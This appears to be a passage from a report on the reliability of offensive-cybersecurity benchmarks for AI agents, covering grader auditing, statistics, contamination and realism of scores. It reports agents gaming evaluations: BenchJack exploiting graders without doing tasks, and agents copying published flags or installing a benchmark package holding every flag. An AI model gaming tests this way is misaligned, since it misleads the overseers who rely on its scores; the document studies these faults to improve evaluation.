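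*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchJack, which analyses a benchmark's scoring and then tries to get the highest score without doing any of the tasks. They applied it to ten popular benchmarks, mostly for programming and computer use. It reported 219 flaws and achieved near-perfect scores on nine of the benchmarks. The scores are more informative than the number of flaws, because many flaws affected only one task. The most damaging flaws arose where the agent and the grader shared an environment, or where the grader relied on results that the agent could alter.

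Repairs often failed to solve the problem. After one round, BenchJack's original attacks rarely worked, but when Wang, Li and colleagues ran BenchJack again, it usually found new ones. The share of tasks it could cheat on fell by more than half in only four of the ten benchmarks. Repeated rounds brought the share below 10% in those four, and to zero in two of them within three rounds. The other six had more basic faults that a small repair could not fix, such as running the agent and the grader in the same process. Isolating the grader while building a benchmark therefore takes much less work than doing it later.

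A third tool has covered far more benchmarks. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used it on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, and it flagged major faults in 25.7% of the tasks. People reviewed 56 of the major findings and fully agreed with 73%, or 91% counting partial agreement, so some of the flagged tasks are probably sound. The tool also misses faults. On Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, it found only 14 of 21 faults that the maintainers had independently decided to fix. It generally found more major faults when it was also given records of agents' runs, which is another reason to keep those records.

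These studies did not test BenchGuard and BenchJack on offensive-security benchmarks, so the tools' hit rates may not carry over. BenchJack's approach should be especially relevant there, because an agent that is good at breaking into computers is also well equipped to exploit a grader. But BenchJack checks only for false passes, so builders need something like BenchGuard, or human reviewers, to find tasks that wrongly fail a capable agent. A clean report from any of these tools doesn't show that a benchmark is sound, but they are cheap enough to run on every task before people decide which tasks to examine more closely.

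### Planning the checks

Testers who cannot inspect every task can inspect a random sample. Suppose they choose 30 tasks from a large benchmark and find no faults. If a share p of all the tasks is faulty, the chance of missing every fault is (1 − p)³⁰. This chance is 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%

The testers can be 95% confident only that the fault rate is below about 10%, so a benchmark of 1,000 tasks could still contain about 95 faulty ones.

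| Tasks inspected, with no faults found | Highest plausible fault rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

If the testers find one fault among the 30 tasks, the limit rises to about 15%. The rule assumes that they choose the tasks at random and notice every fault in the tasks they inspect. It also assumes that the tasks are largely independent, unlike RangeFactory's networks, which reuse each chain of flaws four times. Sampling is hardly worthwhile for a benchmark of only 40 tasks, and the testers should inspect them all.

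Suppose one person has 40 hours to check a benchmark of 200 tasks. The reference exploit, the do-nothing agent and the reset test should run on every task, because once written they need mostly machine time. For web targets, it is also useful to run an agent that only browses and shops like an ordinary customer, since it would catch a flag that comes with a purchase. An automated audit of all 200 tasks would cost about $60 at BenchGuard's price for BIXBench, though security tasks may cost more.

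The person could then spend 15 hours inspecting 30 randomly chosen tasks, at half an hour each. Reading about 20 runs would take another 20 hours, if each log takes about an hour, as it did for practised graders in the DeepRed study. The person would spend the last five hours sorting the auditor's findings and writing up the known faults.

Those 20 runs should be the most suspicious, such as passes on the hardest tasks and failures on the easiest. If the model passed only a few tasks, the person should read all the passes first. With three passes out of 40, one false pass would account for a third of the score. But runs chosen because they look suspicious cannot be used to estimate the overall fault rate, so the report should keep them separate from the random sample.

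With 400 hours for the same benchmark, the plan could be:

- 100 hours for someone who did not build the tasks to inspect all 200 of them
- 100 hours to write near misses and alternative exploits for 50 tasks, if each task takes two hours
- 200 hours to read 100 randomly chosen passes and 100 randomly chosen failures, with two people reading some of the same runs to see how often they agree

If none of the 100 passes were false, the false-pass rate would probably be below 3%. The sample of failures would reveal broken targets and graders that reject valid attacks. It would reveal less about tasks that no one has solved, because a reader may not be able to tell whether the agent lacked the skill or the task was impossible. If there are many such tasks, it would be better to use some of the reading time to have an expert attack them.

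Four hundred hours is a lot, but it is less than the 1,000 to 4,800 hours needed to build 200 tasks by hand at CVE-Bench's pace. Whatever the budget, the automatic checks should run again after every change to the benchmark, because a repair to a shared grader or network can break tasks that worked before.

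## Reproducing a result and maintaining a public benchmark

Even a valid test can give a result that nobody else can obtain. Reproducing a result can mean rerunning the original code, getting the same score with an independent set-up, or reaching the same conclusion with different tasks. Each requires something different from whoever published the result.

| Aim | What the publisher has to fix or release | What agreement shows |
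|---|---|---|
| Rerun the same code | Container images, package versions, prompts, scaffold, exact model version and settings, budgets, random seeds and traces (full records of the runs) | The released files do produce the published result |
| Get the same score with a fresh set-up | Benchmark version, list of tasks, build instructions, grader, budgets, rules on internet access, number of attempts, treatment of refusals and broken tasks | The score does not depend on one team's machines |
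| Reach the same conclusion with different tasks | A precise statement of the claim, and the rules for choosing tasks | The conclusion is about attackers, and not only about one set of tasks |

### Freezing the software

A container image preserves most of a target's software, and a package lock file records the exact version of every component so that a later rebuild doesn't install newer ones. In *CVE-Bench v2.0*, Zhu, Kellermann and Kang describe adding lock files to their benchmark. But a container uses the kernel of the machine it runs on, and one of their tasks had problems on modern Linux kernels until they fixed it. They also chose more cautious time limits and retry counts, presumably because a slow machine could make an otherwise successful attempt fail.

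The software versions on the attacker's machine also need to be recorded. *CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists about 100 tools and files on that machine, most with a version number. Three are marked only "latest", so a reader would need the original image to find out which versions were used.

CyberEvolver, an agent that rewrites its own scaffold after failed attempts, is also an example of the third aim. The researchers compared it with 16 attempts by the unmodified agent, using four models on three benchmarks, one of which was run in two settings. CyberEvolver solved more tasks in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark setting, by an average of 13.6 percentage points. The conclusion that rewriting helps is therefore based on more than one set of tasks, although all the results come from one team.

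### When a hosted model changes or disappears

Most commercial models run only on their developer's servers, so the developer can change a model without changing its name, adjust its safety filters or withdraw it. Results can also depend on the user's account. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on Cybench rose from 9.4% to 87.2% after OpenAI verified the testers' account.

Once a provider withdraws a model, nobody can rerun it to check a surprising result or test it on a corrected version of the benchmark. A comparison between the old model and its successor may then have to rely on scores from two different tests. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) tested three models, but its follow-up experiment covers only two because Anthropic had withdrawn Claude 3.5 Sonnet by then.

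If a model acts as the judge, its version matters too. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used two models to review 150 runs that other benchmarks had marked as failures, and it recommends explicit version numbers for tasks, environments and graders. However, its own records identify one judge only as Claude Sonnet, without the exact revision.

Models with downloadable weights avoid most of the problem, because anyone can keep a copy. Their users still have to identify them properly. Fan and colleagues publish the sampling settings for all four of their models, but call one Qwen3-235B-A35B in the main text and Qwen3-235B-A22B in the appendix.

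Traces are the best protection for results from hosted models. If someone later finds a fault in the grader, they can regrade the old runs without rerunning the model. This only works if the traces contain the evidence the new grader needs. A list of commands, for example, may not show what the target's database contained at the end of the run.

Maintainers can also run one downloadable model on every version of their benchmark, with the same scaffold and settings. If the model's score moves by more than chance would explain, the benchmark has changed.

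### What ten runs can show

Even with identical software, two runs of an agent can differ, because the model chooses its words partly at random. A success rate therefore needs a confidence interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true rate in about 95% of repeated experiments. For small numbers of runs, the Wilson interval is a good choice:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

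Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of runs and z is 1.96. For 3 successes in 10 runs, the centre is 35.6% and the margin is 24.8 points, so the interval is about 11–60%. For 6 successes in 10 runs, the interval is about 31–83%.

These are the results of two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network. The intervals overlap widely. Overlap alone doesn't prove that two rates are compatible, but a direct test also shows that chance could plausibly explain the difference. If two equally good checkpoints had nine successes between them, their totals would differ by three or more in about 37% of comparisons. The newer checkpoint may well be better, but these runs are weak evidence for it.

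Testers need about 42 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between rates of 30% and 60%. At $85 per run, AISI's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, the 84 runs needed to compare two models would cost about $7,100. A government institute can afford that, but it is a lot for a university group that wants to compare ten models.

The interval matters most when an agent never succeeds. Ten failures in ten runs give a Wilson interval of 0–28% for the success rate. An agent that breaks into a network one time in five would fail ten times in a row about 11% of the time, so a developer should not treat that result as proof of safety.

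### More runs or more tasks

Extra runs make the estimate for a particular task more precise. They don't show how the agent would do on other tasks. Suppose a benchmark has n tasks and the agent attempts each m times. If the tasks are a random sample of the kind that interests the testers, the variance of the average score is

(B + W/m) / n

where B measures how much the agent's true success rate differs between tasks, and W measures how much its results vary between runs of the same task. More runs reduce only the second term. More tasks reduce both.

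In practice B can be much larger than W. Fan and colleagues' unmodified agent, using Kimi-K2.5, made 16 attempts at each of CVE-Bench's 40 tasks without a description of the flaw. It succeeded in 18.3% of single attempts and solved 20.0% of the tasks at least once, which means it solved eight tasks nearly every time and never solved the other 32.

If those eight were equally easy, B is about 0.134 and W about 0.016. The table shows how these values affect the margin of error.

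| Design | Total runs | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 40 tasks, 1 run each | 40 | 12 points |
| 40 tasks, 16 runs each | 640 | 11 points |
| 640 tasks, 1 run each | 640 | 3 points |

Treating the 640 runs as independent would give a margin of error of 3 points, when the correct figure is about 11. Fan and colleagues found that increasing attempts per task from 4 to 16 raised the share of tasks solved by an average of only 1.4 points across all their models and benchmarks.

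Repeated runs are still the right choice for questions about the particular tasks, such as whether a new scaffold makes an agent more reliable on them. They are also necessary on an expensive range like The Last Ones, where nobody can build 640 alternatives. But the result then applies only to that network, and testers can't put a confidence interval on how the agent would do on others.

### One name, several tests

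CVE-Bench, the set of 40 web attacks, has changed since its first release. Version 2.0 corrected graders and made the set-up more reliable. According to Fan and colleagues, version 2.1.0 then replaced uploading a file, one of the eight attack goals, with the usually harder goal of running code on the server. A "CVE-Bench score" can therefore mean several things, as seen in the results that Fan and colleagues report or collect.

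| Attacker | Version | Tasks | Attempts per task | Solved without a description of the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best agent in the original paper | Original | 40 | 5 | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, from OpenAI's system card | 1.0 | 34 | 1 | 90.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5, unmodified agent | 2.1.0 | 40 | 1 | 18.3% |
| Kimi-K2.5 with CyberEvolver | 2.1.0 | 40 | Up to 16 | 37.5% |

GPT-5.3-Codex is probably much better at these attacks than Kimi-K2.5, but the gap between 90.0% and 18.3% doesn't measure how much better, because the models ran in different scaffolds and OpenAI excluded six tasks from its figure. The omission alone can't explain the gap, since GPT-5.3-Codex would score between about 77% and 92% on the full set, depending on how many of the six it solved.

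The version could matter more, since version 1.0 still had the faulty graders. Nobody can correct the old score by subtracting the published effect of the repairs, because the published figures for that effect are inconsistent. If the checklist study's drops of 32.5% and 10% are percentage points, they equal 13 and 4 tasks, but Zhu and colleagues write that the repairs affected nine and three. Either the percentages measure something else or the counts are incomplete. The correction would also differ between agents, because a strong agent may not have used the shortcuts.

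A separate benchmark from 2025, also called *CVE-Bench*, tests whether agents can repair flaws, and its best agent repaired 21% of them. Even a citation of the right paper can be ambiguous, because Zhu and colleagues revised their *CVE-Bench* paper three times between March and June 2025.

NYU CTF Bench has a similar problem with its list of tasks. Lee and colleagues started with 210 tasks and found 26 that needed attention. Nine lacked the files needed to build their containers, seven relied on unavailable addresses or internal networks, five had lost essential files, and five only looked faulty because of their creators' unusual choices. They repaired about ten and used 180 tasks in their evaluation. They had also set aside four for development, so the total comes to 180 only if they left out all 26, including the repaired ones, which a reader can't confirm without a list of task names.

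Fan and colleagues started from 200 tasks and dropped eight that did not start reliably or lacked files. Lee and colleagues had repaired three of those eight. A third study, from April 2026, used all 200. A repair that stays in one team's copy doesn't help the next team, so maintainers need a way to accept corrections and publish them in a numbered release.

Some faults appear only across many runs. In one NYU task, each connection could leave a process running on the target, and these processes eventually used up its memory. An agent that connected often could spoil the task for itself or the next agent. Fan and colleagues added code to clean up the processes.

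They also fixed a timing fault in CVE-Bench's WordPress tasks. The grader recorded the website's state before WordPress had finished setting up its database, so it could count WordPress's own changes as a successful attack. Zhu and colleagues had already fixed this kind of timing problem in version 2.0. Either that fix was incomplete, or running the tasks in a new framework brought the fault back.

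Fan and colleagues changed how tasks run in AutoPenBench, a set of 33 penetration-testing tasks. The original is built to run one task at a time, with fixed network ports and names, so parallel runs would interfere with each other. The new framework gives every run its own network and containers. The number of tasks is again uncertain, because the researchers divide successes by 33 but their table of computing costs lists 29 evaluated tasks. CyberEvolver's 24 successes with Kimi-K2.5 are a 73% success rate out of 33 tasks, but 83% out of 29.

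A repair can also make a target less realistic. Three CVE-Bench tasks use the same version of the same program, so one running copy contained all three flaws, and an agent could use an easy flaw to pass a task about a harder one. Zhu and colleagues restricted the program's features differently in each task. This makes the scores easier to interpret, but each target now differs slightly from the program that people installed.

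Maintainers should keep old versions available and, after any update that changes scores, run a few agents on both the old and new versions to show roughly how much the update affected the results. Anyone who publishes a score should name the benchmark version and the tasks, because without them the score may be impossible to compare with others.

### Contamination and live contests

A benchmark can also change without anyone editing it, because its solutions spread. The model may have seen a solution in training, or the agent may find one online during the test.

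Lee and colleagues tried to avoid both by entering agents in contests that were still running, before anyone had published solutions. Their system, CTFusion, uses a single team account so that many AI teams don't distort the scoreboard. A program between the agents and the contest keeps a separate record for each agent, so a challenge that one agent has solved still appears unsolved to the others. The program passes on only the first correct flag for each challenge and checks later answers itself.

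The researchers tested GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each with two scaffolds, in five contests in July and August 2025. The agents had three attempts at each challenge and about $3 per attempt. On average they solved 6.3% of the live challenges and 14.4% of those in NYU CTF Bench, which reuses challenges from 2017 to 2023. These models are now old, and current ones would score much higher on both sets, but the difference between the two scores still needs explaining.

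The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The published percentages imply 176 live challenges, and the gap is about 2.5 times its standard error even if each challenge counts only once. The two main remaining possible explanations are that the models knew the old challenges or that the live ones were harder.

Lee and colleagues compared the difficulty of the old and live contests using the weights that CTFtime, a site that tracks these contests, gives to each event. The weights reflect who took part, how they placed and how the community voted. The average weight was 31.64 for the old contests and 39.64 for the live ones. The researchers call the two sets broadly comparable, but the difference suggests that the live contests were harder. The weights also apply to whole events, and a prestigious contest can include easy challenges, which are the ones that weak agents solve.

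In a second experiment, Lee and colleagues told the agents not to use prior knowledge of the challenges. Successes on the old set fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. They see this as a sign of contamination, but the evidence is weak because a model may be unable to ignore what it remembers, and the instruction may also discourage it from using ordinary security knowledge. A fall of 14 could also plausibly be due to chance. They acknowledge that they can't separate contamination from difficulty and describe their analysis as suggestive.

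The evidence about web search is much stronger. Adding a search tool to one scaffold raised its average score on the old challenges from 12.59% to 24.07%. The logs contained 71 attempts to cheat, 63 by copying a flag and 8 by following a published solution. The higher score represents 62 more successes across the three models, so cheating could account for nearly all of the improvement. In one run, the agent installed the benchmark's own software package, which contained every flag, and printed the one it needed.

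The size of the increase depends partly on the prompt, which told the agent to begin with a web search. For some types of challenge, the example plan also suggested looking for "techniques and solutions". Another agent with the same tool might cheat less. In a live contest, testers can leave the search tool on because no solutions have been published.

Memorisation is harder to detect. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* attributed very few flags to memory, but it counted only cases where an agent recalled the flag itself. An agent that remembered the method and then carried out the attack would look like one that had worked out the method itself, because the trace records its actions and not where the idea came from.

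A better comparison would match old and new challenges by the share of human teams that solved them. If the agents still did much worse on the new ones, difficulty would be a poor explanation for the gap. The three models ranked in the same order on both sets, so contamination may matter less to someone who only wants to rank models. But they had only 25, 22 and 18 successes in 352 live pairings of scaffold and challenge, so the order could easily have been different.

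### Where Cybench stands

A benchmark is saturated when the best agents solve nearly all of it. A chart in Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* gives Cybench scores of 10% in early 2024 and 82% in November 2025. These scores are not strictly comparable, because some developers used only part of the benchmark and some older scores in the chart were lowered to correct for contamination.

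In 2026, Kassianik and colleagues reported 94.1% for GPT-5.5 on 39 of Cybench's 40 tasks. In August, *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* tested six strong models, including GPT-5.5, and the median share of Cybench runs that recovered a flag was only 36%. The most likely causes of the difference are connection faults, like the one that stopped Claude Opus 4.8 from reaching a target, and the scaffold. Budget doesn't explain it, because the later study allowed $3 per attempt and the earlier one allowed $2.10. The models weren't much weaker either, since even DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap model, reached 86.4% in the earlier study.

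The higher figure is therefore the better guide to what current models can do. At 94.1%, an agent leaves only about two of the 39 tasks unsolved. Those tasks may be hard or broken, or the agent may have failed them by chance, and a better model can solve at most two more. Cybench is still useful for checking that a new scaffold works or for testing small models, but it can no longer measure the gap between the strongest models.

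### Public and private tasks

Publishing a benchmark's tasks lets other people find faults in them. Outsiders found the missing files in NYU CTF Bench and the timing fault in CVE-Bench's WordPress tasks because they could download and run both benchmarks. But publishing the tasks also lets agents find the answers and lets developers train on them, deliberately or not.

Irregular argues for private tasks for this reason. Its Atomic Tasks each test one skill, such as analysing an unfamiliar network protocol, and the company says it designs them not to overlap with public challenges. On the hard ones, the best models scored close to zero until mid-2025 and roughly 60% by late autumn. This is better evidence of growing skill than a rise on Cybench, because the models are unlikely to have seen the tasks. But Irregular doesn't say how many hard tasks there are, so readers can't calculate a confidence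 interval. It also says that better scaffolds contributed to the rise, and outsiders can't tell by how much.

Private tasks also saturate, because keeping them secret prevents leaks but doesn't stop models from improving. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on Irregular's short tasks in two areas.

There are several ways to get some of the benefits of both.

| | Live contests | Generated variants | Held-back sets |
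|---|---|---|---|
| Protection against leaks | Strong until people publish solutions | Blocks memorised flags, but often not memorised methods | Strong while the tasks stay secret |
| Can others check the tasks? | Yes, if the organisers keep them available | Yes, if the generator is public | Only people with access |
| Can testers repeat the test? | No, the contest ends | Yes | Yes, but each use risks a leak |
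| Comparison between years | Poor, as every contest differs | Good if difficulty stays the same | Good until the set saturates |

Live contests are the hardest to reproduce. Lee and colleagues could not repeat their runs often enough to calculate reliable confidence intervals before the contests ended. The targets may also disappear. Lee and colleagues looked at 192 online contests from the first eight months of 2025 and could not identify the software behind 73 of them, because the sites had closed or restricted access. They still recommend giving priority to live tests and using fixed benchmarks as secondary evidence. That suits someone who wants to know whether an agent can solve new challenges today much better than it suits an institute that tracks progress over several years.

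Generated variants range from trivial to substantial. CVE-Bench now creates its secrets when a target starts, from a seed that testers can set, so an agent can't pass by remembering an old password, but the flaw and the method of exploiting it stay the same. RangeFactory goes further by arranging known flaws into new chains and networks, though a model that has memorised each exploit still has an advantage.

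A held-back set is most useful if the builders choose it at random from the same pool as the public tasks. The two sets are then equally difficult on average, so a large gap between an agent's scores on them suggests contamination. Suppose an agent solves 60 of 100 public tasks and 20 of 50 hidden ones. Chance would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time. If the agent instead solved 4 of 10 hidden tasks, its success rate would be the same, but chance would produce such a gap about 20% of the time. CTFusion could not make this comparison because its old and new challenges came from different contests.

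Testing a hosted model exposes the hidden tasks to its developer, so the testers need the developer's agreement not to keep the tasks or train on them. They also need someone independent to inspect the hidden tasks, because a broken one would otherwise lower every agent's score without anyone outside noticing.

The builders of a new 150-task benchmark could reasonably publish 100 tasks and hold back 50. They could release the hidden tasks, with their traces and graders, once the best agents solve nearly all of them. By then there would be little reason to keep the tasks secret, and outsiders could check the scores that developers had already relied on.

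## What a score says about real attackers

Suppose an agent solves 60% of a benchmark's tasks and someone concludes that it could break into a hospital. For that to follow, several other things must also be true:

- The agent can combine single exploits into a complete attack.
- It can find weaknesses without anyone telling it where they are.
- The hospital's staff and security software would not stop it.
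- The hospital's network has weaknesses of the kind that the tasks tested.
- The person who wants to attack the hospital can get the agent to do it.

There is now some evidence on each of these, though much of it comes from models that newer ones have overtaken.

### From one machine to a network

Each network in RangeBench, the benchmark from *RangeFactory*, has three vulnerable machines that the agent must take over in order. In the main experiment, the agents were told which flaw each of these machines had and given any passwords they needed.

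| Model | Took the first machine | Took all three | Failed after taking the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 73.8% | 55.7% | 24.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.8% | 41.2% | 34.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.8% | 36.2% | 37.4% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 44.3% | 23.5% | 47.0% |

The last column gives the share of runs that took the first machine but did not finish the attack. A test of single vulnerabilities measures something close to the first column of results. Treating that column as the success rate for the whole network would overestimate Kimi-K3's rate by 18 percentage points and put GPT-5.6-Luna's at nearly twice its actual value. To get past the first machine, the agent has to make its next exploit work from the machine it has just captured.

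Multiplying the single-machine rate by itself also gives a poor estimate of how often an agent can take over a network. For Kimi-K3, 0.738³ is 40%, well below the 55.7% it achieved. Runs that succeed on the first machine have a better than average chance on the next, partly because RangeBench counts refusals as failures and a model that refuses usually does so at the start. Testers who want the network success rate therefore have to measure it on networks.

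### Finding the weaknesses

Real attackers rarely have a list of the flaws on each machine. Kimi-K3 completed 55.7% of the attacks with full information, but only 15.4% when it received just the entry address and the objective. Adding a map of the network raised this to 20.1%. GPT-5.6-Luna's success rate fell from 23.5% with full information to 4.5% with only the address. Some of the difference may come from the models' prior knowledge, because the full information names public CVEs that could have appeared in their training data.

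The published range of 24.5–47.0% for unfinished attacks therefore comes from the easiest condition. According to the run records, when Kimi-K3 had only the address, 46.3% of its runs took over at least one machine, and about two thirds of those did not finish the attack.

Each model also did worse on larger networks, by roughly 10 percentage points when the number of visible machines rose from about 7 to about 50. However, each run had a one-hour limit, and on the largest networks the median run took 60.0 minutes for GLM-5.2 and 63.7 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The limit probably cut off about half of these runs, so larger networks might hinder an attacker with more time much less.

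### When the target is defended

AISI says that its ranges lack active defenders, defensive tools and any penalty for setting off alerts. An agent can therefore guess thousands of passwords there with no consequence except the time it takes.

*PACEbench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models against a simple defence, a web application firewall, which inspects requests to a website and blocks suspicious ones. Three of the benchmark's 32 tasks include such a firewall. Of the others, 17 have a single vulnerable machine, 7 have several machines that may or may not be vulnerable, and 5 require moving from one machine to another. The three firewalls were up to date and had no publicly known flaws. Each model had five attempts at every task, and no model got past any of the firewalls.

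Liu and colleagues concluded that the models of the time did not pose a general threat. That conclusion was too broad even in 2025, since three of the four commercial models they tested were small, cheap versions. Some of the failures might also have happened without a firewall. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved only 7 of the 17 tasks that involved a single undefended machine. Running the same three attacks with the firewalls switched off would show how much difference the firewalls made.

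*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* makes this kind of comparison with AI defenders, which can change passwords, block traffic and shut down suspicious programs. The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6. The first experiment used two networks and gave the attacker 60 minutes. The smaller network has a Struts flaw at its entrance, as Equifax's did. The table shows the flags the attacker captured when the defenders also ran on Opus 4.6.

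| Defence | Network of 6 machines | Network of 30 machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One defender on one machine | 4 of 6 | 18–21 of 30, depending on the machine |
| A defender on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One defender in control of every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

The zeros are less impressive than they look because, on the larger network, the defenders blocked so much traffic that every server became unreachable. A hospital that did this would keep the attacker out but lose the use of its own systems. A defended range needs a penalty for interrupting normal service, like the one in attack-and-defence contests.

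The second experiment used two exercises from CYBER RANGES, a company that builds ranges for military and government clients. The defender had a 30-minute head start, full documentation and the administrators' passwords. On a company network with no defender, the attacker took over 11 of 13 machines in about 4 hours. Against an Opus 4.6 defender, it took over 6 in 12 hours but still gained control of the network's accounts. The defender had changed the staff passwords but left the default password on the monitoring system, whose logs contained the new passwords. When a smaller model, alias2-mini, defended the same network, the attacker again took over 11 machines.

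The other exercise had about 15 machines belonging to two organisations. Without a defender, the attacker eventually took all of them, but this needed about 48 hours over several sessions. It took none in the two defended runs, which lasted only 7 and 5 hours. In the first undefended session, which lasted 4 hours, the attacker took 3 machines, so a fairer comparison is 3 against 0. In one of the defended runs, alias2-mini put its firewall rules on its own machine and never detected the attack. The attacker failed mainly because of strong passwords and other protections in place from the start.

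The paper's main claim is that defenders reduced the attacker's success to 0–55%. The 55% is 6 of the 11 machines that the attacker took without a defender. The range excludes weaker defences, such as the single defender that still lost 4 of 6 flags and the alias2-mini run in which the attacker did as well as before. Each pairing in the CYBER RANGES exercises was run only once, so the results show that a good AI defender can slow or stop a strong attacker, but not how often it would.

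The attacker was also noisy, despite instructions to be stealthy, and made 6,192 login attempts in one run. The researchers acknowledge that this probably made the defenders look better at detection than they would be against a careful attacker. But noise only helps defenders if their systems flag it. When AISI ran agents against a test copy of its own systems, with the same detection tools as the live ones, a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity.

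### AI agents and professionals on a live network

When the company network from CYBER RANGES was undefended, the attacker used default passwords, reused passwords and ordinary administrative tools, and exploited no software vulnerabilities. A benchmark made of CVEs would not have tested these methods, so it also matters whether agents can use the other weaknesses found in real networks.

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had security professionals and AI agents look for vulnerabilities in a university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines. They paid ten professionals $2,000 each and asked them to spend at least 10 hours on the task. They also ran several existing agents and two versions of their own, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model assigns tasks to other agents and a separate component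 checks the findings. All participants had an account with a student's permissions.

The researchers scored each valid finding for severity and for how hard it was to find and exploit. The table compares the agents' scores with their Cybench results, where those are available.

| Agent | Cybench tasks solved | Score on the live network | Professionals it beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS with several models | – | 95.2 | 9 of 10 |
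| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 48.6% | 53.2 | 5 of 10 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | – | 38.6 | 2 of 10 |
| CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 35% | 23.6 | 0 of 10 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 45.9% | 19.4 | 0 of 10 |

ARTEMIS and CyAgent, both running GPT-5, solved almost the same share of Cybench, but ARTEMIS scored nearly three times as high on the live network. CyAgent also did slightly better there with Claude Sonnet 4 than with GPT-5, although GPT-5 had the higher Cybench score. Each agent had only one live run, so small differences mean little. But the large gap between ARTEMIS and CyAgent suggests that Cybench did not measure an ability that mattered on a big network, probably keeping track of many possible targets for hours.

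The best version of ARTEMIS submitted 11 findings, 9 of them valid. The version with GPT-5 also submitted 11, but 6 were valid. The best version came second on severity and third on difficulty, so its high rank does not depend much on how the researchers weighted the two. In one kind of error, the agent treated a redirect to the login page as a successful login with a default password.

ARTEMIS could not operate graphical interfaces, and it missed a serious flaw that 80% of the professionals found using one. But it broke into an old server that the professionals had given up on because their browsers refused to load its page. Lin and colleagues also gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws that ARTEMIS had missed, and it found each flaw at one or more hint levels. This suggests, as RangeBench does, that noticing a weakness was harder than exploiting it.

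The paper's summary lists ARTEMIS at $18 an hour and a professional at $60. But $18 is the cost of the GPT-5 version, which beat half of the professionals. The version that beat nine of them cost $59 an hour.

This is the most realistic study described here. However, it did not test whether an agent could avoid being caught, because the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have stopped. Ten hours is also short for a penetration test, which usually lasts one to two weeks, and ten volunteers may not be typical of the profession. All the models are now old, so current agents would probably do better.

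### What an agent adds to a person

These experiments measured what an agent can do alone. Uplift is how much AI improves a person's results, and it depends on what the person could already do. If an agent can complete an attack 90% of the time without help, a novice who could never do it gains up to 90 percentage points by learning to start the agent. An expert who already succeeds 85% of the time has little to gain except speed.

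*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that AISI commissioned from RAND to measure uplift. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three multi-stage attacks. Half could use AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical backgrounds. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. Most of the estimated benefits were not statistically significant, though a trial can miss a real benefit. For example, if each group had 40 novices and AI raised their completion rate from 30% to 48%, a trial would have only about a 40% chance of finding a significant difference. Half of the participants with AI encountered refusals, which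 may have reduced the benefit.

Sperisen and colleagues later gave the same challenges to Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts that required no security knowledge and intervened only when a process got stuck. They conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out these attacks.

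That is a reasonable inference, but the researchers were running the agent themselves. Testing real novices would show how many could install it, notice when it was stuck and get it going again. The models were also newer than those in the trial, so the change from chatbot to agent may not account for all of the improvement. In at least one case, a model used progress that another model had already made on the target. The researchers treat this as a warning about real systems that a previous attacker has left partly compromised. It also means that the second model's success doesn't show that it could have done the whole attack from the start.

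Other studies suggest that skilled people get more out of AI. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports on a competition run by Hack The Box, a security training company, with 120 teams that used AI agents and 958 that did not. Experienced teams did better with AI, while less skilled teams did worse. The teams that used AI may have differed from the rest in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial would provide. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) offers a possible explanation. Under time pressure, many teams stopped working alongside the AI and handed it whole tasks. Experts gave it more technical detail and got better results.

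These findings need not conflict with the larger gain for novices in RAND's trial. AI can supply the basic knowledge a novice lacks for an easy attack, but a harder attack may require someone who can recognise when the AI has gone wrong. If agents become reliable enough to need no correction, experts' advantage should shrink, and results for the agent alone will become a better guide to what a novice can do with it.

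### How governments and developers use scores

AISI tracks the length of cyber tasks that AI models can complete, partly to help governments prepare. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had lowered its estimate to 4.7 months, for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Over a year, the length would grow 2.8-fold at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and in May AISI said it was unclear whether they marked a new, faster trend.

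The February estimate does not depend heavily on any one model, since it stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. It is close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculates from METR's software tasks. But all of AISI's tasks could be unrepresentative in the same way. Few of them are long, and AISI has few human completion times for the long ones.

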